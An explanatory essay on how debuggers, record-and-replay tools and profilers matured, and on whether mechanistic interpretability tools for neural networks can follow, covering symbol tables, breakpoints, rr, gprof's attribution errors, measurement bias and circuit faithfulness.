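# How program comprehension tools matured and whether tools for neural networks will follow

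## Programs, trained networks and the comparison between them

A program comprehension tool is software that helps a person find out what a program does and how it does it. Debuggers stop a running program so that a programmer can look at its memory, and profilers measure where it spends its time. Disassemblers turn the numbers that a processor executes into readable instructions. Decompilers produce something like the source code a programmer might have written. These tools are mature in the sense that people who did not build them use them routinely and can check the results.

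Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want similar tools for neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognition. They try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many call this reverse engineering, a term borrowed partly from software, and some expect their tools to mature as debuggers and decompilers did. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what made the older tools possible and how much a trained network has in common with a program.

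### One function in three forms

The function below, from the University of Washington's lecture slides *Machine Code & C* (2016), adds two numbers and stores the result. The two comments, between slashes and stars, are for human readers, and the compiler ignores them.

```c
/* Put the sum of two numbers where dest points. */
void sumstore(long x, long y, long *dest)
{
    /* t holds the sum on its way to memory */
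    long t = x + y;
    *dest = t;
}
```

This is source code, in the programming language C. The word `long` is a type: it marks `x` and `y` as whole numbers, 64 bits long on this machine. The star marks `dest` as the address of a place in memory where such a number can go. No processor can execute this text. A compiler translates it into instructions for a particular kind of machine, an assembler encodes the instructions as numbers, and a linker joins the pieces into one file that runs. That file is the binary. Inside it, `sumstore` takes up seven bytes:

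```
<sumstore>:
  48 01 fe    add  %rdi,%rsi      ; add x to y
  48 89 32    mov  %rsi,(%rdx)    ; store the sum
  c3          retq                ; return
```

The left column holds the bytes. A disassembler translated them into the assembly language next to them, which is a readable notation for the same instructions. The notes after the semicolons explain the instructions in English. The names with percent signs are registers, small storage slots on the processor, which hold `x`, `y` and `dest` when the function starts. The first instruction adds `x` to `y` and leaves the sum in the register that held `y`. The second copies the sum to memory, and the third returns to whatever part of the program called the function. The variable `t` no longer has its own storage location because it shares a register with `y`.

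The instruction set fixes the meaning of `48 01 fe` as "add". It defines the state of the machine (its registers, its memory and its position in the program), the instructions available, and the effect of each one on that state. Intel and AMD build different chips for the same instruction set, so the seven bytes do the same thing on both. Eager (2012) writes in *DWARF Debugging Format* that, for a compiler writer, the architecture manual defines correct machine language. People settled the meaning of each operation before anyone wrote the program, which can be called designed semantics.

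The label `<sumstore>` has a different status, because the processor never uses it. It belongs to the symbol information, which a compiler can store beside the machine code for a debugger to read. In DWARF, the format that Eager describes, this includes the names of functions and variables, their types, and a map from each line of source to its address in the binary. Companies often strip all of it out before they ship a program. When the Washington slides run a disassembler on Microsoft Word, the tool reports that the file has no symbols. What remains of `sumstore` after stripping is this:

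```
48 01 fe 48 89 32 c3
```

Anyone with the manual can still recover the three instructions, but the names, comments and types are gone. The processor adds signed and unsigned numbers in the same way, so a reader cannot tell from the bytes whether `x` could be negative. In an example from Stanford Computer Science's *Introduction to Assembly*, a short loop that adds up a list of numbers becomes ten instructions, and all that remains of the loop is a comparison and two jumps. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) compiled a C function called `createDimensions`, with arguments `arr` and `size`, and then ran the result through Ghidra, a widely used free decompiler. The function came back as `FUN_00101140`, with arguments `param_1` and `param_2`. The recovered code computes the right result, but a reader has to work out from the arithmetic what the result is for.

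A specification is a statement, separate from the program, of what the program is supposed to do. For `sumstore`, it might be "store the sum of the first two numbers at the given address". If the two numbers are so large that their sum does not fit into 64 bits, the processor drops the overflow and stores a negative number. Deciding whether this is a bug requires a specification, because the program's bytes don't show what it was supposed to do.

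A program is deterministic if the same input and starting state always give the same run. `sumstore` is deterministic, but large programs often are not, because they read changing values, such as the time, from the operating system and run several threads at once in an order that nobody controls. The tool rr, which began at Mozilla, can record a run of such a program and repeat it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) explains that rr does this by recording everything that reaches the program from outside and running only one thread at a time. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) reports that this approach produces large log files and markedly slows programs that do much in parallel.

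### What training produces

A neural network is also a list of arithmetic operations, and people write the list. They call it the architecture. A typical element, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $b = 0$, this neuron adds two positive numbers, much as `sumstore` does. But people rarely set $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ by hand. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples and shifts each value slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting values are called weights, or parameters. The neuron's output $a$ is called an activation.

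Real networks stack such operations in layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as $a^{(0)} = x$ and the activations of each later layer as $a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, a function of the previous layer's activations. The last layer's activations are the output. The weights, written $\theta$, stay fixed after training, while the activations are computed afresh for every input.

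The people who build a network know every operation in it and can print every weight, but they may still not know what the network does with them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers only have to design the training process. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. The use of weights does not in itself make a network hard to understand. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network that an AI model wrote by hand, weight by weight, to play the video game Breakout. Two AI models recovered its program from the weights without running it.

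### Features, circuits and tests

To explain a trained network, researchers need to divide it into parts they can understand. Single neurons were the obvious candidates, and some do respond to one recognisable thing, but many others respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this may be because networks represent more properties than they have neurons, and so have to spread those properties over shared neurons.

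Most researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. If $h$ is the list of activations in a layer and $\phi$ the direction, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers define the term differently, however. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict some concept and to have a causal effect on the behaviour tied to it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and require further evidence to show that it means anything. Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying formal definitions are hard to find. A claim to have "found the feature" for, say, dishonesty can therefore be stronger or weaker depending on the definition used.

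A circuit is a set of features or components in the network, together with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who did much to found the field, gave an example in his February 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. An image-recognition network called InceptionV1 contains a car detector, which is connected to a window detector and a wheel detector in the layer before. The weights on these connections make the car detector respond when there are windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

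That explanation needs testing. The usual test is an intervention, which means changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output. If we overwrite the `add` instruction in `sumstore` with instructions that do nothing, the function stores `y` instead of the sum, so the addition happens at that instruction. In a network, researchers ablate a feature or neuron by setting it to zero or to its average value, or they replace its value with the one it had on another input.

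Such a test shows less than people tend to claim. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If some activations merely correlate with refusals, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the activations affect refusal under the conditions of the test. Neither finding shows that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism will withstand a new way of getting around it.

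Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches the computation that the network really performs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates it from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what produced the output. For circuits, Barez and colleagues break it down into two measurements. Let $M$ be a score for how well the network performs the behaviour, averaged over many inputs:

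$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{intact})} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all else ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

A perfect circuit would score 1 on both. They report that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, whereas an account of the three instructions in `sumstore` explains all of their behaviour.

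### Olah's comparison

The best-known statement of the analogy between programs and networks is Olah's informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. It describes a network's parameters as a binary program and the architecture as the "exotic" virtual machine (a processor imitated in software) that runs it. The first two columns follow Olah's pairs, and the third applies them to the function above.

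| Neural network | Ordinary program | In `sumstore` |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Program binary | The seven bytes |
| Architecture | Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | A chip with this instruction set |
| Activations of a layer | Program state, memory | Contents of registers and memory |
| Neuron or feature direction | Variable or memory location | The register that holds `y`, then the sum |

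The comparison is worth taking seriously because people can understand code without trying every possible input. `sumstore` accepts $2^{128}$ different pairs of numbers, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to get through them. Yet anyone who can read three instructions knows what happens for every pair. Olah calls code a "non-exponential description" of behaviour, meaning that it covers a huge space of inputs without listing them. Networks have far larger input spaces, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. But their weights are a finite description too, even when there are hundreds of billions of them, and people do eventually understand very large binaries such as operating systems.

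Considering only realistic inputs leaves far fewer to study. Olah once had some hope for this approach but came to think that it does not help enough, because another object could enter almost any photograph from any side. Researchers can also study toy networks with few inputs, or explain what a network does near a single input, but neither approach solves the problem for the network as a whole.

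The argument establishes that a compact description exists, but not that people can read it. Olah adds the condition "if we can somehow understand them". Understanding depends largely on knowing what the variables represent. A line such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for, and a weight is equally meaningless to someone who does not know which features it connects. Reverse engineers of software have to work out where one variable ends and the next begins, but they get some help because processors handle memory in bytes and programmers keep related bits together. Some layers of a network similarly tend towards one feature per neuron, but this tendency is much less dependable, since some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

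In the 2023 talk, Olah describes a difference that the table leaves out. Software developers start with a plan, write source code and turn it into a binary. With a network, developers go straight from a training objective to the parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". The aim is to produce something like source code afterwards. It need not be Python, since Olah considers the weights to be the code already, once somebody has worked out what they connect. Olah guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but admits to knowing little about how people reverse engineer ordinary software.

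People who use a decompiler are trying to recover source code that once existed, and they can sometimes compare the result with the original. Interpreting a trained network offers no such comparison, because nobody wrote the algorithms it learned. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still states the aim as reverse engineering, which means understanding small parts of a network in isolation, with explanations that eventually add up to an understanding of the whole.

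### Seven questions

Similarity between two objects is not enough to make the tools for one work on the other. The tools for programs developed under particular conditions, and seven questions help determine which of those conditions held in a given case, whether the object is a binary, a chip or a language model.

1. Does each basic operation have a defined meaning? For `add`, the manual supplies one. A multiplication inside a network is just as well defined, but the purpose of a particular weight is not, so it matters at which level one asks.

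2. Is there a specification? It may be a manual, a standard or a set of tests. Without one, people can find out what a system does and still be unable to say whether it is doing it wrongly.

3. Can a run be repeated? Repetition lets an investigator change one thing and compare. Olah counts it among the field's advantages over neuroscience that researchers can record every activation without damage, on as many inputs as they like, and hand the identical network to a colleague.

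4. Is there ground truth, an independently known right answer against which to check the tool? The original source code can play this part for a decompiler.

5. Did anyone make the parts for people to read? Programmers choose names and divide their work into functions partly for the sake of the next programmer, and some of that order survives compilation.

6. Do the makers help? A company that ships symbol information does. One that strips it out does not, and some go further: the Washington slides point out that Microsoft's licence for Word forbids reverse engineering.

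7. Who needed the tool enough to pay for it? Mozilla's developers started rr because they spent a great deal of time on debugging and found the existing recording tools hard to deploy.

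## Debuggers

The people who built the first stored-program computers did not expect to spend much time looking for mistakes. Cox (2008), in *The Discovery of Debugging*, sums up their plan as "think hard, write the program, done". At the University of Cambridge, Maurice Wilkes's group ran the first programs on its new machine, EDSAC, in May 1949. The second program, meant to print a table of primes, failed, and a correct version did not run until two days later. Wilkes then wrote a 126-line program to solve the Airy equation. It contained 20 mistakes, according to Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999), and some were slips in punching the tape, such as a V for a U. Wilkes later recalled realizing by June that "a good part of the remainder of my life" would go into finding such errors.

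In 1951 Stanley Gill, a colleague of Wilkes, published *The Diagnosis of Mistakes in Programmes on the EDSAC*. According to *History of Software Diagnostics, Observability, and Debugging* (Vostokov, 2026), the methods used on the EDSAC included routines that checked a program as it ran, selective printing of memory locations, and inspection of memory after the program stopped. Machine time was scarce, so all of these methods were compromises. A complete trace took too much machine time, and a few printed values could easily miss the cause. Inspecting memory afterward showed the program's final state, but an instruction that ran much earlier might have stored the wrong value there.

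### Names instead of addresses

Two decades later, many programmers still never saw their programs run. They handed in a deck of cards and got back a printout. If the program had failed, the printout might include a dump, a listing of the machine's memory. In *A Survey of Current Debugging Concepts* (Kocher, 1969), programmers on a NASA satellite project said they found dumps adequate on the whole, although a system crash could destroy the dump. They worried that better debugging aids would use too much memory and running time.

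Researchers at MIT could sit at the TX-0, a small experimental computer, and intervene while their program was in the machine. A utility called UT-3 let them inspect memory from a typewriter, but only by numerical address. To see a variable, they had to work out its address, and do so again after every change that moved it. In 1959 Jack Dennis and Thomas Stockham wrote a replacement, FLIT, which accepted the names that programmers had used in their own code. The assembler already had a table of those names and their addresses, which it needed to translate the program, and a debugger could use the same table.

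In 1961 programmers at MIT brought the idea to the PDP-1, a commercial machine from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and called the result DDT, for DEC Debugging Tape. FLIT and DDT were also names of insecticides. DDT had single-letter commands and could print the contents of a memory location as an instruction, a decimal number or an octal number. Users could also patch the program in memory by typing in new instructions. According to Kocher, after an afternoon of patching, the program in memory no longer matched the source on paper, and reconciling the two was slow and error-prone.

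Eight years after DDT, such tools were still unusual. In a survey, Kocher estimated that interactive work made up about one per cent of all computing, and found few if any systems with a comprehensive package for debugging by name. Kocher predicted that the share might reach half within five years and nearly everything within ten. The obstacle was mostly economic. A debugger that waits for a person to think ties up the machine, which was too expensive on large computers until time-sharing let many people use one at once.

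### How a breakpoint works

A breakpoint is a place in the program where the programmer wants it to stop. Kocher called it perhaps the central notion of interactive debugging, and it still is. Suppose a programmer wants to stop `sumstore`, the seven-byte function from the previous section, after the addition and before it stores the sum. On an Intel or AMD processor, the debugger changes one byte:

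```
original:         48 01 fe 48 89 32 c3
with breakpoint:  48 01 fe cc 89 32 c3
```

1. The debugger reads the first byte of the store instruction, `48`, and keeps a copy.
2. It writes `cc` in that place. This is a complete instruction, one byte long, that makes the processor interrupt the program and hand control to the operating system. Programmers call it a trap.
3. The program runs at full speed until it reaches the trap. The operating system suspends it and notifies the debugger, which can now read and change the registers and memory. If `x` was 2 and `y` was 3, the register that held `y` contains 5.
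4. When the programmer wants to go on, the debugger puts `48` back and moves the processor's position back by one byte, to the start of the restored instruction. It then has the processor execute that single instruction.
5. The debugger writes `cc` again, so that the breakpoint works next time, and lets the program continue.

The trap has to be this short because some instructions, including the return at the end of `sumstore`, are only one byte long, and a longer trap would overwrite the instruction after them. Traps also make conditional breakpoints possible. When the program reaches the trap, the debugger tests a condition such as `x > 1000` and resumes the program if the condition is false. Some versions of DDT could already do this, or skip a breakpoint a given number of times before stopping.

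Even with better machinery, a programmer using breakpoints must already have some idea where the bug is. Lieberman and Fry (1995) make this complaint in *Bridging the Gulf Between Code and Behavior in Programming*, and add that even recent programming environments offered only the tools of thirty years before: traces, breakpoints, inspection of the stack (the list of function calls in progress) and perhaps line-by-line stepping.

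### From an address back to the source

At the stop above, the processor's state shows only that execution has reached byte 3 of a function and that a register contains 5. The programmer wants to see a line of C and a variable called `t`. Some early systems avoided this problem by interpreting the source directly. QUIKTRAN, for instance, executed FORTRAN programs one statement at a time, so it always kept track of the current statement. Compiled programs run much faster, but the debugger then needs a map from machine addresses and registers to source lines and variables, and only the compiler has the information to produce it.

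DWARF, the format for symbol information mentioned earlier, grew out of work on a C compiler and debugger for Unix at Bell Labs in the 1980s. For `sumstore`, the part of the map that matters here comes to something like this:

| Bytes | Source line | Where the variables are when the instruction starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | `long t = x + y;` | `x` in `%rdi`, `y` in `%rsi`, `dest` in `%rdx` |
| 3–5 | `*dest = t;` | `x` in `%rdi`, `t` in `%rsi`, `dest` in `%rdx` |
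| 6 | `}` | as above |

The debugger looks up byte 3 and highlights `*dest = t;`. If the programmer asks for `t`, the debugger finds an entry that gives the variable's type, `long`, and its current location, `%rsi`. It reads the 64 bits in that register and prints them as a signed number because the type is `long`. A table with a row for every instruction would be enormous for a large program, so DWARF stores the table as a compact series of commands from which the debugger rebuilds the rows.

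Optimisation can leave gaps in the map, as `y` shows at the same stop. The addition has overwritten `y` with the sum, and the compiler did not save `y` because the function never uses it again. GDB, a widely used debugger on Linux, reports a variable in this state as "optimized out". The value is still recoverable here, because `x` survives and $y = t - x$. DWARF can express such a formula, but the compiler has to detect that it applies and record it.

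Compiler optimisation makes code harder to follow in a debugger, especially in larger functions. An optimising compiler moves instructions forward or back to keep the processor busy, so the highlighted line jumps about as a programmer steps through the code. It may copy a small function into each of its callers, so that one line of source corresponds to several places in the binary, or delete a calculation whose result nothing uses, so that a line corresponds to none. With optimisation turned off, the compiler usually gives each variable its own place in memory and keeps the instructions for each line together. This makes it easy to match the source to the binary, but the program is slower and not quite the one customers run.

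### Programs that do not repeat

Programmers typically use a debugger by running the program, seeing something wrong, and running it again with a breakpoint a little earlier. This works only if the bug comes back. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 7. The counter should end at 9, but if both threads read 7 before either writes its result, it ends at 8. The outcome depends on when the operating system switches between the threads, and stopping one at a breakpoint changes that timing. Clocks, network traffic and a user's keystrokes can also make a bug hard to reproduce.

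Record and replay, the approach rr takes, gets around this by repeating one captured run, ideally the one that failed. rr's developers, Robert O'Callahan and colleagues, explain in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* that recording only the input from outside is enough because processors are mostly deterministic. Given the same registers and memory, nearly every instruction does the same thing each time.

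Most input arrives through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to read a file or receive data. During recording, rr saves what each call returns and writes to memory. During replay, rr sets a temporary breakpoint on the instruction that would make the call, runs the program up to it, skips the instruction and fills in the saved results. A few instructions also let in information from outside, such as one that reads a clock inside the processor. rr intercepts that one and records its value.

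Threads are harder to replay. rr runs only one at a time, choosing those with higher priority first and alternating between those with equal priority. It sometimes interrupts a thread so that another can run, and the replay must interrupt it at exactly the same instruction. To identify that instruction, rr records the contents of the registers and how many conditional branches (points where the program chooses between two paths) have been completed. On the Intel chips that the developers used, this was the only suitable count that was reliable. The processor's instruction counter, for example, may count an instruction twice if it has to wait for a page of memory. Because the processor can signal a given branch count dozens of instructions late, rr sets the signal to come early during replay. It then puts a breakpoint at the address of the interruption and lets the program run to it repeatedly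 until the count and the registers match.

A debugger that can replay a run exactly can also appear to run it backwards. rr saves checkpoints, each of which typically takes less than ten milliseconds to make. To go back, it returns to a checkpoint and replays forward to the moment the programmer wants. A programmer who finds a wrong value in memory can therefore look for the instruction that put it there. EDSAC programmers could not do this with the memory left after a failure. Lieberman and Fry trace reversible debuggers back to 1969, and their own prototype kept a complete history of a program's execution, though only for part of Lisp. rr made reverse debugging work on unmodified programs as large as Firefox.

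O'Callahan and colleagues measured the overhead on a four-core laptop. The last two columns give running time as a multiple of normal.

| Task | Normal run | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 15,200 files | 1.04 s | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Compile a program, up to eight jobs at once | 20.99 s | 7.85 | 11.93 |
| JavaScript benchmark | 32.73 s | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Firefox tests for web forms | 23.74 s | 1.49 | 1.01 |
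| Network test of Samba, a file server | 31.75 s | 1.57 | 1.23 |

Recording with rr slows compilation much more than the other tasks because compilation benefits from several cores and starts 2,430 mostly short-lived processes. Restricting it to one core made it 3.36 times slower even without recording. The slowdown for the other tasks is modest. Many users lose more speed by switching from an optimised build to a debug build than by recording with rr.

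*Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* objects to large log files, but the developers of rr measured logs of between 0.08 and 19 megabytes per second after compression and found that storage was not a concern in practice. Both views can be right, because a programmer chasing a known bug records a few short runs, while a team waiting for a test that fails once in several thousand runs has to record all of them.

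Running one thread at a time also hides some bugs. When threads run on separate cores, one core's writes to memory may become visible to another in an unexpected order, and rr can never reproduce these weak-memory effects. Other bugs appear only when a switch between threads comes at a particular moment, which rarely happens under rr's regular schedule, so rr's developers added a "chaos mode" that makes the schedule partly random. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a tool that checks concurrent systems against a specification, with every test run recorded in rr. When the tool finds a violation, a developer can replay the run and stop at the operation in question. The operation can be identified by its timestamp because even the clock readings repeat in the replay. The paper reports that this worked on every system it evaluated, except for weak-memory effects.

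### Automating the search

Researchers have long tried to relieve programmers of guessing where to look. Program slicing, which dates from around 1980, starts from a variable with a wrong value and collects every statement that could have affected it. In realistic programs the collection is usually too large to be useful. A later family of methods compares runs that fail with runs that pass. Tarantula, one of the best known, gives each statement $s$ a score:

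$$\text{suspiciousness}(s) = \frac{f_s/F}{f_s/F + p_s/P}$$

Here $F$ and $P$ are the numbers of failing and passing runs, and $f_s$ and $p_s$ are how many of each executed the statement. If two of ten runs fail, a statement that ran only in those two scores 1, and one that ran in all ten scores 0.5. The programmer gets a list of statements with the most suspicious at the top.

Researchers usually judged such methods by how high the faulty statement ranked on the list. In 2011 Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, instead gave the list to people. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students, some with years of industry experience, had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. In a 2,403-line version of Tetris, square blocks rose when the player rotated them. In NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads XML files, a correct file produced an error about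 mismatched tags. One group had Tarantula's list for Tetris and the other had it for NanoXML. For the other bug, each group used only the ordinary debugging tools in Eclipse, a common programming environment.

On Tetris, students with the list took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average, against 14:14 without it. On NanoXML the times were 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real saving of a minute or two. Among the ten students who solved both bugs, those with the list were clearly faster on Tetris, at 8:51 against 14:28. That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected this group after the fact, based on its performance.

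A follow-up with ten more students tested whether the faulty statement's position on the list mattered. For one of the two groups compared, the researchers moved the faulty Tetris statement down from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML statement up from 83rd to 16th. That group was somewhat slower on both tasks, even NanoXML, where the change should have helped, but again the differences were not significant.

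The logs of what students did are more informative than the times. Students jumped around the list instead of working down it in order. More than a third of their moves skipped at least one entry, by ten places on average, and they kept reversing direction. Of the ten students who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the tool then. The others continued for another ten minutes on average, because they could not see what was wrong with a line of code out of context. They wanted to see the values of variables, the names of the surrounding functions and why the statement was on the list. One student who knew NanoXML gave up on the list and found it faster to use breakpoints.

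Two bugs in two small programs are limited evidence, but when Xie and colleagues later revisited the question with 17 debugging tasks, they found that a tool of this kind could even weaken programmers' ability to detect faults. Whyline, which has a different design, did better in a study that Parnin and Orso describe. It lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. It then shows the statements responsible and takes further questions about them. Among 20 people working on two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with a traditional debugger. Whether users can follow the connection from the faulty line to what they saw go wrong seems to matter more than whether the tool can identify that line.

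Parnin and Orso found only a handful of studies of this sort from the previous thirty years, with fewer than 100 participants in total. Debuggers had become standard tools without much experimental evidence of how much they help.

### What debuggers were given and what people had to build

One of the conditions in the seven questions, that each operation has a defined meaning, was met from the start. The programmers who wrote FLIT and DDT could rely on the same manual as everyone else who programmed their machine. Processor designers later added traps and a way to execute one instruction at a time, so people writing debuggers did not have to improvise them.

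Compiled programs also had readable parts, but only in their source code, and compilation discarded most of the names and structure. Debuggers recovered these through symbol tables and later through formats such as DWARF, and compiler writers had to do more work each time a new optimisation disrupted the match between source and machine code. This help came directly from the people who made the software. It was easy to obtain because the people who debug a program usually wrote it, or work with those who did, and have every reason to keep the symbols.

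A small program on EDSAC ran the same way each time without extra work, provided the hardware worked correctly. Making a modern browser's runs repeatable took rr's developers perhaps five person-years, and they depended on the luck that a suitable branch counter and Linux security filter already existed. Other engineers had designed both for different purposes, and they had been available for only a few years. An attempt to move rr to ARM processors failed because of how those chips handled shared memory, and in 2017 most cloud providers did not give customers access to the branch counter.

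Programmers have rarely had trouble checking a debugger's output against ground truth. If a debugger shows that `t` is 5, the programmer can make the program print `t` and compare. rr's developers can do a similar check on a larger scale by taking checksums of memory during recording and comparing them with the replay.

The debugger doesn't need a written specification, because it only shows what happens and the programmer decides whether that is wrong. This works best when the programmer already knows what should happen. Of the 24 students, 18 fixed the Tetris bug and only 10 fixed the XML bug, perhaps partly because the correct behavior of a square block in Tetris is more widely known than the finer rules of XML.

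Early users who needed a debugger enough to pay for one could often write it themselves. Dennis and Stockham, who were not on the TX-0's staff, wrote FLIT as volunteers. Mozilla was in much the same position half a century later when it developed rr.

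## Profilers

A program can give the right answer and still be too slow. Its programmer then needs to know which part to speed up, and a debugger is little help because it shows one moment at a time. A profiler summarizes a whole run, usually by listing how often each part ran or what share of the running time it took.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth gave the name "profile" to a table of how often each statement in a program runs. In the summer of 1970 he spent three months with about a dozen students and people from the software industry studying programs in FORTRAN, a language for scientific computing. *An empirical study of FORTRAN programs* (Knuth, 1971) recommended that all computer systems provide profiles. A small part of the code often took half the running time or more, so rewriting the right few lines could make a program much faster. Programmers later spoke of a "90/10 rule",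 by which a tenth of the code takes nine tenths of the time. One of Knuth's examples reached 90 per cent, but many were near 50, according to *Re: 90/10 rule... source?* (2004), a message to a forum on compilers.

### Counting and sampling

A profiler can count how many times each statement in a program runs. Ingalls (1972), in *Execution Time Analyzer*, patented a tool that read a FORTRAN program and wrote out a copy with counters added. The user ran the copy, and the tool then printed the source with the final counts. These counts are exact, and they are the same on every run if the program is deterministic. But they don't measure time, and a statement that runs a million times may take less time than one that runs once and reads a large file.

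Alternatively, a profiler can sample, interrupting the program at regular intervals to record which instruction it has reached. If 30 out of 100 samples fall inside one function, that function took roughly 30 per cent of the time. The manual for GNU's version of gprof, a profiler described below, gives the expected error as the square root of the number of samples. A function that runs for one second, sampled every hundredth of a second, collects about 100 samples, give or take 10, so the estimate is off by about a tenth of a second. A longer run reduces the relative error if every moment has the same chance of being sampled.

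### gprof and the cost of a call

By the mid-1970s Unix had a profiler, prof, that listed the time each function took. Such a list can be hard to use when a program has many small functions. If a function that formats numbers takes a fifth of the time, the programmer will want to know which part of the program keeps calling it. Graham, Kessler and McKusick (1982) built gprof to answer that question because they were trying to speed up their own code generator.

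gprof both counts and samples. The compiler adds a short piece of code to the start of each function, which records where the call came from. Meanwhile the operating system notes the program's position sixty times a second. After the run, a separate program passes each function's time up to its callers:

$$T_r = S_r + \sum_e T_e \cdot \frac{C_{r,e}}{C_e}$$

$T_r$ is the total time attributed to function $r$, and $S_r$ is the time spent in $r$'s own code. For each function $e$ that $r$ calls, $C_e$ is the total number of calls to $e$, and $C_{r,e}$ is the number made by $r$. If $r$ made 40 per cent of the calls to $e$, then 40 per cent of $e$'s time is attributed to $r$.

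This is correct only if calls from different callers take the same time on average. Suppose a function takes 100 milliseconds in all, 90 of them in a single call from A and the other 10 in 99 calls from B:

| Caller | Calls | Time really spent | Time gprof charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 ms | 1 ms |
| B | 99 | 10 ms | 99 ms |

A programmer who trusts the last column will work on B, where there are at most 10 milliseconds to save.

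Graham and colleagues called this a "simplifying assumption" and warned that it could hide callers whose calls were unusually slow or fast. GNU's manual also describes the callers' times as estimates that rest on an assumption about the program. But gprof prints these estimates in the same columns as the measured times, without marking which are which. In *How profilers lie*, the blogger yosefk doubts that people who don't specialize in profiling would understand what the warning implies. That criticism came more than thirty years after the original paper, when gprof was still widely available.

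gprof was useful all the same. Its developers ran it on itself and removed one bottleneck after another until reading the data files took the most time. They also recommended it for finding one's way around somebody else's program. To change the format of a program's output, for instance, a programmer could look up the function that writes the output and trace its callers back to the code that needs changing.

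### When the setup changes the result

gprof's error lies in how it divides up the time. The measured time can itself be misleading, even for a whole program, as Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, found when they asked a routine question: do programs run faster if the compiler gcc uses its optimisation level O3 instead of O2? They took twelve C programs from a standard benchmark suite and ran each one 5,940 times, mainly on two machines with different Intel processors.

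They varied the order in which the linker joined the pieces of the program and the size of the environment variables, which are text settings that Unix passes to every program it starts. Neither should have affected the result. On the benchmark perlbench, O3 looked anywhere from 7 per cent slower to 8 per cent faster, depending on the link order. On another, lbm, it ranged from 12 per cent slower to 9 per cent faster as they lengthened a setting that the program never read. These were extreme cases. The typical range was about two percentage points for link order and one for the environment on the newer machine, and eight and four on the older one. Runs of the same setup agreed closely, so repeating the test in one setup would have made a researcher more confident in a wrong answer.

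The researchers suspected that the settings shifted the program's stack in memory and so changed how variables lined up with the processor's internal buffers. To test this, they made the stack start at the same address whatever the size of the settings. The effect disappeared for every benchmark except perlbench, which also copies the settings into another area of memory. When the researchers fixed that area's position too, most of the remaining effect went away.

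Mytkowicz and colleagues then reviewed 133 recent papers from four leading conferences. None of the 88 with a section on experiments dealt adequately with this kind of bias, and the median reported speedup was 10 per cent, which such effects could obscure. To counter the bias, they varied the setup on purpose and averaged the results. Over 484 setups, O3 made perlbench 0.7 per cent faster, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points.

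### Four profilers, different answers

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Java Profilers* (Mytkowicz et al., 2010) compared four common profilers, xprof, hprof, JProfiler and YourKit, on the same Java programs. The profilers often identified different methods (Java's term for functions) as taking the most time. At least some of them had to be wrong, but nobody had a correct profile to compare them with.

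Burchell and Marr (2025) got around this by changing the programs. In *Divining Profiler Accuracy*, they slowed a chosen method by inserting a calculation of Fibonacci numbers, and found that the profiler often did not attribute the extra time to that method.

The cause was the timing of the samples. Java programs run on a virtual machine, which can safely pause them only at certain places, called yield points or safepoints. All four profilers waited for the next yield point before taking a sample. The researchers explain, in a passage quoted in Pendleton's *Improving accuracy of Java profilers* (2010), that the compiler may leave yield points out of a loop to make it faster. A sample that should have landed in the loop then lands somewhere after it, and the profiler may attribute the time to another method. As a result, the busiest loops in a program can be missing from the profile. Manson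 (2010) adds that the profilers' mistakes differed because attaching a profiler changes how the virtual machine compiles the program, which moves the yield points.

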